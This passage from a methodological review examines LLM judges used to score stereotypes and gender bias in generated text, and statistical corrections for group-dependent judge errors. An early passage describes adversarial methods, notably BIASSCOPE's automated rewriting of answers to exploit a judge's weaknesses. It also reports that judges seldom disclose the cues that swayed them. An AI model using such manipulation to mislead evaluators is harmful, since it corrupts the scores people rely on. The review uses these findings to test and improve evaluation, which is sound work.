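Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, measured how strongly tone affects a judge. Using their framework, CALM, they had a judge choose between two answers, then choose again after a change that should not matter. They also repeated the question unchanged as a baseline. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone changed between 20% and 35% of choices, depending on the judge, while plain repetition changed at most 3%. The judges generally preferred unemotional answers. The study tested judges from 2024 or earlier on answers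 to factual questions, but a judge with the same preference could easily mistake the warmth of communal language for weak writing.

CALM also tests whether judges react to **the author's identity** by adding a statement that an answer's author is, for example, Black, female or a refugee. ChatGPT changed its choice in 32% of pairs when this statement was added, compared with 9% when it judged unchanged pairs again. The two rates were almost identical for Claude 3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo, so the experiment gives no sign that the statement affected them. GPT-4-Turbo's rates were 15% and 14%, so the 15% alone would make it look more sensitive to identity than the comparison suggests.

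Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, found a larger effect when the label was an insult. They had judges score answers from 1 to 10, then score the same answers with a note saying the writer belonged to a disliked group (their example was "an extremist"). The note lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by 0.94 points on average across nine sets of questions, and by 2.03 on BBQ, the social bias test with Maria and John at the gym. Extremists are not a demographic group, so this doesn't show prejudice against women or Black people. But notes about well-liked groups also lowered the BBQ scores, by 0.50 points, so the judge may penalize any mention of identity when the question is about social groups.

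Xu and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the model. They compared its internal numerical representations of an answer with and without a biasing note, and calculated the direction in which the note shifts them. Adding this shift to the representation of a clean answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from that of a biased answer nearly restored the normal score. Random shifts of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect. Researchers with access to a judge's internals could use this measurement to flag doubtful scores. On three sets of questions it had not seen, a simple detector ranked a lowered score as riskier than a fair one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text.

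These tests cover only distractions that someone thought to try. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for others. One model rewrites the wrong answer in a pair to appeal to a suspected weakness, the judge chooses between the answers, and the first model searches the judge's explanations of its mistakes for further weaknesses. One weakness found this way was a tendency to overvalue unusual information. Exploiting the weaknesses that the procedure kept raised the error rates of seven small judges by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Some of that rise is due to selection, because the procedure keeps a weakness only if exploiting it raises errors on the same test set used to measure the rise.

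Lai and colleagues also used their method to build a harder test, on which four of five strong models did no better than guessing. All of these questions have a correct answer. If style can mislead a judge about mathematics, it may mislead the judge at least as easily about a polished biography, where nobody can look up the right score.

### Rerunning, rewording, reordering and reversing

Kumar and colleagues ran their judge a second time on 200 responses, with its randomness set to the minimum. It gave the same stereotype label to 188 of them, or 94.0%. This figure measures the judge's agreement with itself, not whether its labels are right. If both labels were equally common, 94.0% agreement would give a kappa of 0.88, about the same as the kappa between the two human annotators.

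The 12 changed labels were concentrated in long-form responses near the scoring threshold. The judge rates each long-form response's framing, tone, argument and conclusion from 1 (no bias) to 4 (explicit bias), and an average of 3 or more counts as stereotypical. A response with four ratings of 3 counts as stereotypical, but if one rating drops to 2, the average is 2.75 and the response counts as fair. Reporting the average as well as the label would show readers how many responses are this close to the threshold.

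The wording of a judge's instructions can move many responses across a threshold at once. When Xu and colleagues told their judges to be strict, the average score for ordinary answers fell from about 8.5 to 5.5 out of 10, but the biasing notes shifted scores by about as much as before. A comparison between two sets of texts can therefore stay much the same under a change of wording that makes any single score meaningless. Researchers can check whether their comparison does by scoring the texts with several versions of the rubric.

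**Order**, which influenced GPT-4o in OpenAI's comparisons, also mattered in CALM. Swapping the two answers changed 17% to 43% of choices, while repeating the comparison without swapping them changed 8% to 14%. Kumar's plausibility task has a similar weakness, although no LLM judges it. The first sentence is always about the marginalized group, and choosing it counts as stereotypical, so a model that tends to choose the second sentence would look fair. This could partly explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.156. Alternating the order would show whether it does.

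**The direction of the scale** should make no difference, because a judge that understands "1 = excellent" can use it as easily as "5 = excellent". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this with seven judges on five sets of texts. They scored each text twice on the normal scale and once on the reversed one, then converted the reversed score s back with 6 − s for a five-point scale. Their measure of the effect is

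Δ = (agreement between the two normal runs) − (agreement between the normal and reversed runs)

The subtraction matters because some judges score inconsistently even without the reversal. On the SummEval summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave matching scores on the normal and reversed scales in 80.8% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 81.9%. But Gemma repeated its scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversal therefore lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4.

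In 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and test set, Δ exceeded the 0.02 that Kim and colleagues allow for noise. They suggest averaging the normal score and the converted one. If a judge answers 3 on both the normal and the reversed version of Kumar's scale from 1 to 4, the reversed score converts to 2 and the average is 2.5. This is below the threshold, so the response would no longer count as stereotypical.

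Kim and colleagues studied quality ratings, where high numbers normally mean good, but on a bias scale high numbers usually mean bad. If judges have learned to associate high numbers with good answers, bias scales may be more vulnerable, which makes the reversed run worth doing.

### Blind spots that judge and generator share

An LLM judge can pass every reliability test and still miss a stereotype because it is common in the judge's training data. Language models learn from similar collections of human writing. If daughters usually comfort and sons usually explore in that writing, one model may write stories that follow the same pattern, and another model, acting as judge, may wrongly rate them as unbiased.

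Using several judges doesn't solve this. Suppose that 30 of 100 stories contain a stereotype, and that 10 of those 30 are of a kind that every judge treats as normal. Two judges each catch 90% of the other 20, independently, and raise no false alarms. The kappa between the two judges will be about 0.88, but each will report a rate of 18% instead of 30%. The kappa between either judge and a reader who notices all 30 would be only 0.68. Comparing judges with people can therefore reveal that the judges miss the same stereotypes, unless the people miss them too.

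If an LLM judge misses some kinds of bias, flattering stereotypes are likely to be among them. In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused 8.7% of the caste prompts with a negative description, such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with a positive one, such as "pure". The figures for race were 13.6% and 3.4%. Refusing to write a stereotype is different from recognizing one, but a judge with the same tendency would object to "women can't lead" and accept "women are naturally caring". The contrast between agency and communion consists largely of stereotypes like the second one.

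In Kumar and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini may have favored its own responses when judging. It was both the judge and one of the seven models tested, and it had the lowest stereotype score on all three tasks it judged but on none of the four scored by rules.

| Task | GPT-5.4-mini | Next lowest model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion (judge) | 0.574 | 0.871 |
| Role association (judge) | 0.070 | 0.352 |
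| Long-form writing (judge) | 0.324 | 0.438 |
| Decision making (rules) | 1.000 | lowest model: 0.910 |
| Plausibility (rules) | 0.696 | lowest model: 0.156 |

GPT-5.4-mini may write fewer stereotypes when it has more freedom. This probably explains most of the role association result, because the label there is nearly factual and the judge would have to misread many responses to produce a score of 0.070. Long-form writing leaves more room for lenient scoring. Comparing the judge with human readers on GPT-5.4-mini's responses alone would test this directly, but the existing check has only about seven long-form responses per model, which is far too few.

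LLM judges sometimes favor their own writing. Ye and colleagues compared the scores six judges gave their own answers with the scores other models gave those answers. Five judges scored their own answers higher, by 0.08 to 1.06 points on a ten-point scale, while ChatGPT scored its own lower. Ye and colleagues recommend using different models to write and to judge. This removes self-preference, but a model from another company may still have learned the same stereotypes.

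In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 sentences in Standard American English and the same sentences in African American English, asked for judgments about the writer, and had an LLM judge rate the answers for bias from 1 to 10. They warn that the judge may reproduce the stereotypes it is supposed to detect, and they had no human ratings to check it against.

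But some of the models' answers can be counted without a judge, which allows a rough check. The judge's scores differed most between the two dialects for Claude Haiku 4.5 (2.03 points), followed by Llama 3.2 (1.19) and Phi-4 Mini (0.25). When the models had to choose adjectives for the writer from a short list, Haiku chose "lazy", "dirty" or "stupid" 19 more times for African American English, Llama 9 more times and Phi 7 more times. The models ranked in the same order when they chose between software engineer and janitor, but not when they decided whether to trust the writer.

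The judge therefore seems to react to open insults and job stereotypes. Counting can't test whether it also detects subtler ones. To test this, researchers could ask people from the group in question to write or select texts with stereotypes they recognize, mix these with ordinary texts, and see how many the judge finds.

### Whose judgment is the standard

All of these checks treat human labels as correct, but even careful people disagree about stereotypes. In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), three people labeled gender stereotypes in 50 pairs of stories per language. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.660 in English and 0.688 in Hindi, and in both languages they agreed more about female stereotypes than male ones. In Kumar and colleagues' separate review of 200 stereotype labels, the disagreements were mostly about health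 and political parties, where associations vary more between cultures.

Researchers usually reduce such disagreement to one label, by majority vote or by averaging. Suppose that 100 people, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, read a story that contains a stereotype about group B. Eight readers in group A and 16 in group B notice it. That is only 24 of the 100, so the majority label is "no stereotype". A judge that gives this answer counts as correct, although 80% of the readers in group B disagree with it.

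Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half the readers rate a pair of stories +1 for favoring boys and half rate it −1 for favoring girls, the average is 0, the same as if nobody had noticed a difference. If two of three readers agree, the third reader's rating doesn't affect the median, so ratings of 0, 0 and +2 have the same median as three zeros.

An LLM judge makes this loss easier to overlook. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that LLM annotators tend to agree with one another more than people do, which can be mistaken for higher quality even when the human disagreement was informative. They also cite evidence that a judge's correlation with human ratings can look artificially high when the raters were unsure of their answers.

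Letting any single objection override the other readers would also be a mistake, because some objections come from misreading. An objection is more likely to be sound when readers with the same background object to the same texts. If 16 of 20 readers from group B object to a story, they are unlikely to have all misread it in the same way, whereas 16 objections scattered across both groups could well be noise.

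To find such patterns, researchers have to recruit enough readers from each group, report each group's results separately and compare the judge with each one. This takes more readers than most studies recruit. With 20 readers from a group, the share who see a stereotype is uncertain by up to about 22 percentage points in either direction, and reducing that to 10 points takes nearly 100 readers.

The researcher still has to decide whose judgments of bias to use, which depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to know whether most customers find its stories biased can reasonably ask a cross-section of them. A study of whether a model demeans Dalits, the castes at the bottom of the traditional hierarchy, needs readers who recognize the insults, and a general panel may contain hardly any such readers.

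## Judge errors that differ between groups, and how to correct them

A judge that agrees well with the labels a researcher trusts can still get a comparison between groups wrong. Agreement is averaged over all the texts, and the judge may make more mistakes, or different ones, on texts about one group. These errors can make a gap appear between groups that a model portrays alike, or hide a gap between groups that it portrays differently.

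### How a judge can create a gap or hide one

Suppose a model writes 1,000 biographies of people in group A and 1,000 of people in group B, and 20% of the biographies in each group contain a stereotype. A judge's false-alarm rate, the share of biographies without a stereotype that it wrongly flags, is 5% for both groups. Its detection rate, the share of stereotyped biographies that it flags, is 90% for group A but only 70% for group B.

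| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped texts flagged | 180 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Other texts wrongly flagged | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Rate the judge reports | 22% | 18% |
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Labels that are correct | 94% | 90% |

The judge's mistakes produce the whole four-point gap, which at about 2.2 standard errors would count as statistically significant. The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The judge is right on 92% of the texts, its kappa with the human labels is 0.75, and its overall rate is exactly 20% because the errors for the two groups cancel out.

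Now suppose that 25% of the texts about group B are stereotyped. The judge reports

0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 21.25%

for group B and still 22% for group A. Group B is worse off by five points, but the judge places it slightly ahead, with an overall accuracy of about 91%.

A validation sample has to be fairly large to reveal such a difference. Kumar and colleagues balanced their 150 human-checked responses across nine kinds of bias, or about 17 each. They concluded that judge quality was "not a significant source of error", but a sample of that size can support this conclusion only for the average error. A researcher needs about 60 stereotyped texts per group to have a four-in-five chance of distinguishing a 90% detection rate from a 70% one. If a fifth of the texts are stereotyped, people would have to read about 300 random texts per group to find that many.

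### Evidence from hate speech

Automatic raters of hateful and toxic language have made errors that differ between groups. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) found that popular hate-speech detectors rated texts as more hateful merely for mentioning certain groups.

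Recent LLMs also treat groups differently. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 5,990 social media comments that people had already rated on ten questions. They modeled the log-odds of an LLM choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers as

θ − δ − α − τ − β

where θ is how hateful the comment is on a scale fitted to human ratings, δ is how severe the question is, α is the LLM's general reluctance to call anything hateful, and τ is the threshold between the two answers. The last term, β, is the LLM's extra reluctance when the comment targets a particular group. An LLM that was equally strict about every group would have a β of zero throughout.

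Of the 126 values of β, one for each pairing of nine LLMs and 14 groups, 82 differed significantly from zero. All nine LLMs rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than their general strictness predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as hateful less readily. The more capable models were still biased, though not always in the same direction as the others. For comments about Black people, they generally underestimated hate, while the less capable models generally overestimated it.

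People wrote these comments, so the results may not carry over to generated biographies, where stereotypes are milder. The human ratings may also depend on the target group, so the study shows that the gap between LLM and human ratings varies by group, but not that the human ratings are always right.

### Correcting each group's rate

If the researcher knows the judge's error rates for a group, they can recover the true rate. Let t be the true rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share d of the stereotyped texts and a share f of the others, so it reports

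r = t × d + (1 − t) × f

Subtracting f from both sides gives r − f = t × (d − f), and therefore

t = (r − f) / (d − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. In the first example it gives

Group A: (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20

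Group B: (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.20

and the false gap disappears. In the second example it gives 0.25 for group B, which restores the real gap.

The correction needs separate error rates for each group. If a researcher pooled the human labels, the detection rate would be 80%, and applying it to both groups would give corrected rates of 22.7% for A and 17.3% for B. The false gap would grow from 4 points to 5.3, so using a shared correction would be worse than making no correction.

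*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this failure on real data, comparing two models instead of two social groups, but the arithmetic is the same. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. An LLM judge graded Qwen's answers much more reliably than Gemma's, and its raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

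Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so d − f was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in the estimates.

Fiedler recommends reporting d − f for each side of a comparison, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a clear warning against using the same error rates for both sides. A correction with shared rates can be wrong even when the interval includes zero, as it did on mathematics questions, where the correction gave a gap of 9 points between models that were almost exactly equal.

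### How uncertain error rates widen the result

A researcher has to estimate d and f from texts that people have also labeled, and this adds uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × d(1 − d)/m₁] / (d − f)²

where n is the number of texts that only the judge labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of human-labeled texts without and with a stereotype.

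Suppose the judge labels 5,000 texts per group in the first example, and people label 100 stereotyped and 100 other texts per group. The raw gap is 4 points, give or take 1.6, which looks conclusive but is wrong. The corrected gap is 0, give or take 7.6, so a real gap of five points is still possible. Labeling more texts with the judge would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human-labeled sample.

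Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels yield a confidence interval less than 10 points wide. The example is unusually favorable because the judge's raw rate is 30%, equal to its false-alarm rate, so the corrected rate is zero and the half of the interval below zero is cut off. If the same judge's raw rate were 50%, their formula would give an interval about 21 points wide.

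The best split of the human labels between stereotyped and unstereotyped texts depends on the judge's errors. In the example above, the false-alarm rate contributes most of the uncertainty because it applies to four-fifths of the texts. The best split for group B has almost twice as many unstereotyped texts as stereotyped ones.

### Combining many judge labels with a random human sample

**Prediction-powered inference** (PPI) corrects the judge's average without estimating its detection and false-alarm rates. People label a random sample of the texts, and the researcher measures how far the judge's rate is from theirs on that sample:

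estimate = judge's rate on the other texts + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 18% of the texts about group B. People read a random sample of 300 of these texts and find stereotypes in 57 (19%), while the judge flags 51 of the same 300 (17%). The corrected estimate for group B is 18% + (19% − 17%) = 20%. The researcher repeats this for group A with its own sample, then compares the two estimates.

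A refinement called PPI++ also adjusts how much weight the judge gets. If the judge is poor, the weight falls toward zero and the estimate approaches the one from human labels alone.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI is more precise than the correction formula. Their variance formulas also show how many human labels a study needs. This table applies them to the second example, where the true rates are 20% and 25%, and assumes that the judge labels a practically unlimited number of texts:

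| Method | Human labels per group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | about 1,090 |
| Correction formula | about 900 |
| PPI | about 540 |
| PPI++ | about 470 |

With only 5,000 judge labels per group, PPI would need about 680 human labels. The judge saves much of the reading, but detecting a gap of this size still takes hundreds of human labels per group. For group B alone, the correction formula gives a less precise estimate than using only the human labels. Lee and colleagues found the same problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the formula to improve on human labels alone.

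Research has found that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few of them. Partly for this reason, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for these corrections, sets a minimum of 15 human labels. Even with 15 labels, the gap in the second example would be uncertain by about 21 points in either direction.

**Design-based supervised learning** (DSL), from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, makes the correction text by text, so that researchers can use the results in a regression. Each text gets the corrected label

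g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

where g is a prediction based on the judge's label and other facts about the text, Y is the human label, R is 1 if a person read the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher selected it for reading.

Suppose that people read one text in ten, and find a stereotype in a text with a prediction of 0.1. The corrected label for that text is 0.1 + 0.9/0.1 = 9.1. The error of 0.9 is divided by 0.1 because each text that people read has to stand for ten. A label of 9.1 makes no sense for a single text, but the average over many texts comes out right. The researcher can then use the corrected labels to compare the groups while adjusting for occupation or the length of the text.

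DSL works however biased the judge is, as long as π is known and above zero for every text. The researcher can therefore have people read half of the flagged texts and only a twentieth of the rest. But if people read only flagged texts, they never find the stereotypes that the judge missed, and those misses are why group B's score is low in the example.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with 90% accurate labels, 95% confidence intervals based on the raw labels contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested DSL on real datasets with 100 human labels each. For detecting misinformation, an LLM with 77.6% accuracy misstated the overall rate by 9.0 points, and DSL removed essentially all of this bias. DSL's typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. For toxicity, where the LLM was only 56.6% accurate, DSL's typical error was 4.9 points,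 compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone, so using the LLM's labels improved the estimate very little.

Researchers can make better use of a judge by keeping its probabilities. A yes-or-no label hides the difference between a 51% and a 99% probability of a stereotype, and *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the full probabilities affects how efficiently human labels can correct the result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that these corrections reduce false findings but do not control how often a study misses a real effect.

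The methods also differ in when a researcher can reuse human labels. The correction formula still works if stereotypes become more or less common, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, so old labels may be usable for a new model. PPI and DSL need human labels for a new random sample of the texts under study.

All of these corrections reproduce the human readers' mistakes. If the true rate of stereotypes were 20% for both groups, but readers noticed every stereotype about group A and only 70% of those about group B, a perfect correction toward their labels would give 20% and 14%, a larger false gap than the judge's own. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compares judges with each group of annotators separately, and researchers can also correct toward each group's labels separately.

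### The swap test

A swap test is an easy way to check for one cause of group-dependent error, and it needs no human labels. The researcher exchanges the names and pronouns in a text, leaves everything else the same, and scores it again. If Laura's hospital biography becomes Daniel's, for example, the LAC classifier should give its sentences the same labels. The test works the same way for an LLM judge.

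Garg and colleagues require that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where f is the score, x the original text, x′ the swapped text and ε, as in group fairness, the tolerated difference. For a comparison of groups, the direction of the change matters too. Suppose that men's biographies score 10 points higher on agency with the original names, and that the same texts score only 4 points higher after the researcher has given them women's names and given men's names to the women's biographies. If names simply add to or subtract from a score, the wording accounts for the average of the two gaps, 7 points, and the names for the other 3.

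A good swap test also includes a comparison for random variation, since an LLM judge's score may change at random. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests LLMs that assess emergency patients, changes gender and first name together, then each alone. One of its comparisons replaces a name with another from the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". If that changes the score as much as switching to a man's name does, the judge is reacting to individual names or scoring inconsistently, and gender may not be the cause. The study also leaves out swaps that make no sense, such as those involving pregnancy.

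Asking the judge whether names influenced it is no substitute for swapping the names and comparing its verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added irrelevant cues to answers, such as the author's supposed age or education. On creative writing, the cues shifted judges' verdicts by about 23% on average, but the judges mentioned them in only about 2% of their explanations. This is a reason for caution about *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), which has the judge imagine the same prompt with the identity swapped and report whether its assessment would change. Making the swap takes little compute and doesn't require the judge to know what influenced it.

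A judge can pass a swap test and still have different error rates for different groups. Suppose a judge misses flattering stereotypes whoever they describe, and these stereotypes are more common in texts about women. It would pass the test by giving "Laura remembers every birthday" and "Daniel remembers every birthday" the same score, but it would miss more stereotypes in texts about women. Garg and colleagues point out more generally that a classifier can satisfy swap-based fairness while completely failing to have equal error rates, and the reverse. Researchers therefore also need human labels for each group.

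### Why masking names can hide stereotypes

If a judge reacts to names, researchers can mask the text by replacing every name, pronoun and group label with a neutral placeholder, so that Laura and Daniel both become "the person". This works well for measuring agency, because whether someone took charge of a team does not depend on their gender.

*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* used masking to check its judge, GPT-4o, which compared messages on 19 qualities, including agentic and communal language. When the researchers replaced gendered words with neutral ones, the ranking of the differences across the 19 qualities barely changed (rank correlation with the original was 0.991 for messages and 0.987 for political arguments), so the judge was responding mainly to the rest of the text. However, a rank correlation stays the same if every difference shrinks by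 the same proportion, so the size of the gaps needs a separate comparison.

Stereotypes are harder to handle, because some remarks are stereotyped only when they are about a particular group. "The person remembers every birthday and keeps the team happy" is an ordinary compliment, but it fits a stereotype about women if the person is Laura. A judge that can't see her name can't detect this. With the name visible, the judge can recognize the stereotype, but the name itself may also bias its verdict. A swap test can't show whether a judge that flags the sentence about Laura but not the one about Daniel is biased or has correctly recognized a stereotype.

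Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric, and their experiments show that ignoring the asymmetry can make a classifier miss toxic comments. They trained a toxicity classifier to give nearly equal scores to texts that differed only in the group named. It missed 83 toxic comments that the original classifier had caught, including, by one author's count, 27 whose toxicity depended on the group. It also caught 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, but none of these depended on the group for their toxicity.

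Masking had further problems in the same study. The masked classifier rated both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" 61% likely to be toxic, so it treated the groups equally partly by raising the toxicity score of a harmless sentence about straight people. It also masked only listed words, and for other identity words the average effect of a swap was 0.090, almost the same as the original classifier's 0.091.

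Eloundou and colleagues partly avoided the dilemma by telling GPT-4o which two groups were being compared but not which group had received which response. This method works only for paired responses. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* instead uses separate scoring instructions depending on whether identity should affect a chatbot's answer. If it should not, the judge penalizes an answer that assumes a person is more or less competent because of their group. If it should, the judge penalizes an answer that replaces relevant information with a stereotype or avoids the question.

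For biographies and stories, the researcher can likewise score agency with the names masked and stereotypes with the names visible. Running the stereotype judge on both versions would show which labels change when the names are masked, and people could read those texts to decide whether the judge had recognized a stereotype or merely reacted to a name. They would still have to read a random sample of the remaining texts, because comparing the two versions would not reveal a stereotype that the judge missed in both.

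## When a difference in agency is a harm

A researcher who has corrected a judge's errors knows how differently a model portrays two groups, but not whether the difference does any damage. Three claims are easy to confuse here, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The texts differ | Matched prompts, enough samples and a measure that agrees with human readers |
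| The difference follows a stereotype | Independent evidence of what people expect of the group, and a difference in that direction |
| The difference hurts someone | A worse outcome for a person, such as a lost job offer, that the wording caused |

Texts can differ without following a stereotype. *Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations* (Bernstein, Macy and colleagues, 2022) found that people writing recommendation letters for jobs in particle physics called women "brilliant" nearly three times as often as they did men. A stereotyped difference can be harmless if it doesn't change what readers think or do. Studies of generated text mostly provide evidence that texts differ and that the differences follow stereotypes. The evidence on harm comes mainly from letters written by people.

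### Reference letters and hiring

In *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009) studied the wording of letters and its possible effect on hiring. They collected 624 letters for 194 applicants to junior psychology positions at one US university between 1998 and 2006. A program counted agentic adjectives such as "ambitious", communal adjectives such as "kind", and two broader sets of words, one about other people and one about thinking, movement and achievement.

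The researchers adjusted for publications, honors, teaching and other parts of the applicants' records. Letters for women still had more communal adjectives and more words about other people, and letters for men had more agentic adjectives. There was no significant difference in the broader set of agentic words. The gaps were small. The published correlation implies roughly one extra communal adjective per thousand words in letters for women.

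In a second study, six psychology professors used a nine-point scale to rate how hireable the applicants seemed. Each professor read 25 letters that all six read and 100 that none of the others did. The researchers had removed names and replaced pronouns with forms such as "he/she", so the professors could not favor an applicant just for being a man.

Letters with more communal wording got lower hireability ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in communal wording was associated with a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in the rating. Neither agentic wording nor the applicant's gender had a significant effect.

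A difference too small to notice in a single letter can still matter when few applicants succeed. In the researchers' statistical model, communal wording puts women's ratings about 0.15 standard deviations below men's, or 0.2 points on the nine-point scale. If ratings follow a bell curve, letters alone decide who gets an interview, and only the top tenth of applicants get one, about 11% of men and 9% of women would be interviewed.

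However, the researchers did not test the effect of changing a letter's wording. A writer with little to report about an applicant's research may write about the applicant's kindness instead, and the professors may have marked the applicant down for the thin research record rather than for the wording. Adjusting for publications reduces this problem but does not remove it.

The word counts were also a weak measure. When three people rated how agentic and communal the letters were, their ratings correlated with the counts at only 0.12 to 0.19. The communal score also included words such as "child" and "mother", which may appear in a letter about a developmental psychologist because of her research topic. Part of the apparent penalty for warmth could therefore be a penalty for working in certain fields.

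Hiding gender has a drawback too, because the study then can't show whether the same wording hurts a woman more than a man. Madera and colleagues cite research that women can face penalties for not acting as people expect women to act. If so, making Laura's letter as assertive as Daniel's might not get her the same result.

### Later studies of letters

Bernstein and colleagues did not reproduce the difference in wording when they analyzed 2,206 letters from 2011 to 2017 for jobs in particle physics, psychology and sociology, using published word lists with a few additions. Letters did not describe women as more communal or men as more agentic in either physics or the social sciences. The physics sample had only 39 women, which could have been too few to detect a modest gap, but the social science sample had 1,045 letters, more than the original study.

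The letter writer's gender may explain some earlier findings. In the social sciences, female writers used about one more communal word per letter than male writers, regardless of the applicant's gender. Women also wrote 51% of the letters for female applicants but only 32% of those for male applicants. A study that ignored the writer's gender would therefore find slightly more communal words in letters for women.

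This explanation accounts for little of the 2009 result. The difference in who wrote the letters would add only about 0.2 communal words to the average letter for a woman, and Madera and colleagues had already adjusted for the writer's gender. The gap may instead vary between departments and periods, or the original sample may have been unusual.

Results from other studies are mixed. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* found no significant gender differences in its main analysis of 431 letters for neurology residents. In *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found that female economists got fewer letters emphasizing ability and more emphasizing hard work, which is a different contrast from the one between agency and communion. In *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy*, Ceci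 and Williams (2026), who also coauthored the study by Bernstein and colleagues, dispute the broader view that bias against women pervades academia.

Wan and colleagues found a gap in ChatGPT's letters. If recent human letters in some fields have little or no gap, the LLM may be reintroducing an old difference rather than simply copying current practice.

### What readers have judged

Small changes in a recommendation letter can affect how readers judge the applicant. In *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, 305 professors evaluated letters with phrases that raise doubts about the applicant. According to *Why so Few, Still?*, such phrases lowered ratings of competence even when they took up one sentence of an otherwise positive letter. The result may not apply to communal words like "kind", because they are compliments rather than explicit reservations.

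Reader tests of generated letters have not measured whether the letters affect hiring. *Gender and Racial Bias in AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation* had ChatGPT write letters for fictional students and asked faculty members to guess each student's race and gender. This can show whether a letter reveals the student's race or gender, but not whether it lowers the student's chances.

A researcher could test for harm directly by having an LLM write letters for Kelly and Joseph from identical records, then randomly assigning the letters to people who make admissions or hiring decisions. If the true effect were 0.15 standard deviations, the researcher would need about 700 independent ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Some readers should see the names and others should see masked letters, to separate the effect of the wording from prejudice against the applicant.

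Harm from stories is harder to test because no single decision depends on them. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that bedtime stories might subtly influence which occupations children think are open to them. To test this, researchers would have to give children different sets of stories over a long period and compare their later beliefs. Word counts can show that sons and daughters hear different language, but not how much it affects them.

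### Whether equal agency is the right target

Many bias scores count a lower share of agentic language as a disadvantage. A critic can object that this undervalues care. A nurse's patience or a teacher's kindness is part of doing the job well, but a method that rewrites communal sentences as agentic ones treats these qualities as flaws.

The way a score combines the two qualities can make this worse. Suppose Daniel's letter has six sentences about his achievements and two about helping colleagues. Laura's has six equally strong sentences about her achievements and four about helping colleagues. A two-label classifier would rate Daniel's letter 75% agentic and Laura's only 60%, because hers has two more sentences praising her for helping colleagues.

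The usual reply is that the problem is restriction, not warmth. A model restricts Laura if it praises her kindness but never puts her in charge, just as the relatives in the stories about older people sound caring while restricting them. It also restricts Daniel if it never describes him as caring. Under this view, a model could correct an imbalance by writing more about men's care without writing less about women's.

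This reply is persuasive, but it requires separate scores for agency and communion, as well as evidence about consequences, which depend on the job. Madera and colleagues found lower ratings for communal wording in applications to a research university, but the same wording might help someone applying to teach young children. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that, even among scientists, particle physicists may value communal traits more than people in some other fields do, because particle physics depends on large collaborations.

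### Equal portrayal and real-world frequencies

Equality between groups can conflict with accuracy about the world. Lum and colleagues use a neutrality score that measures how far a model is from writing equally many men and women in each occupation:

neutrality = (1/O) Σ |p_male − p_female|

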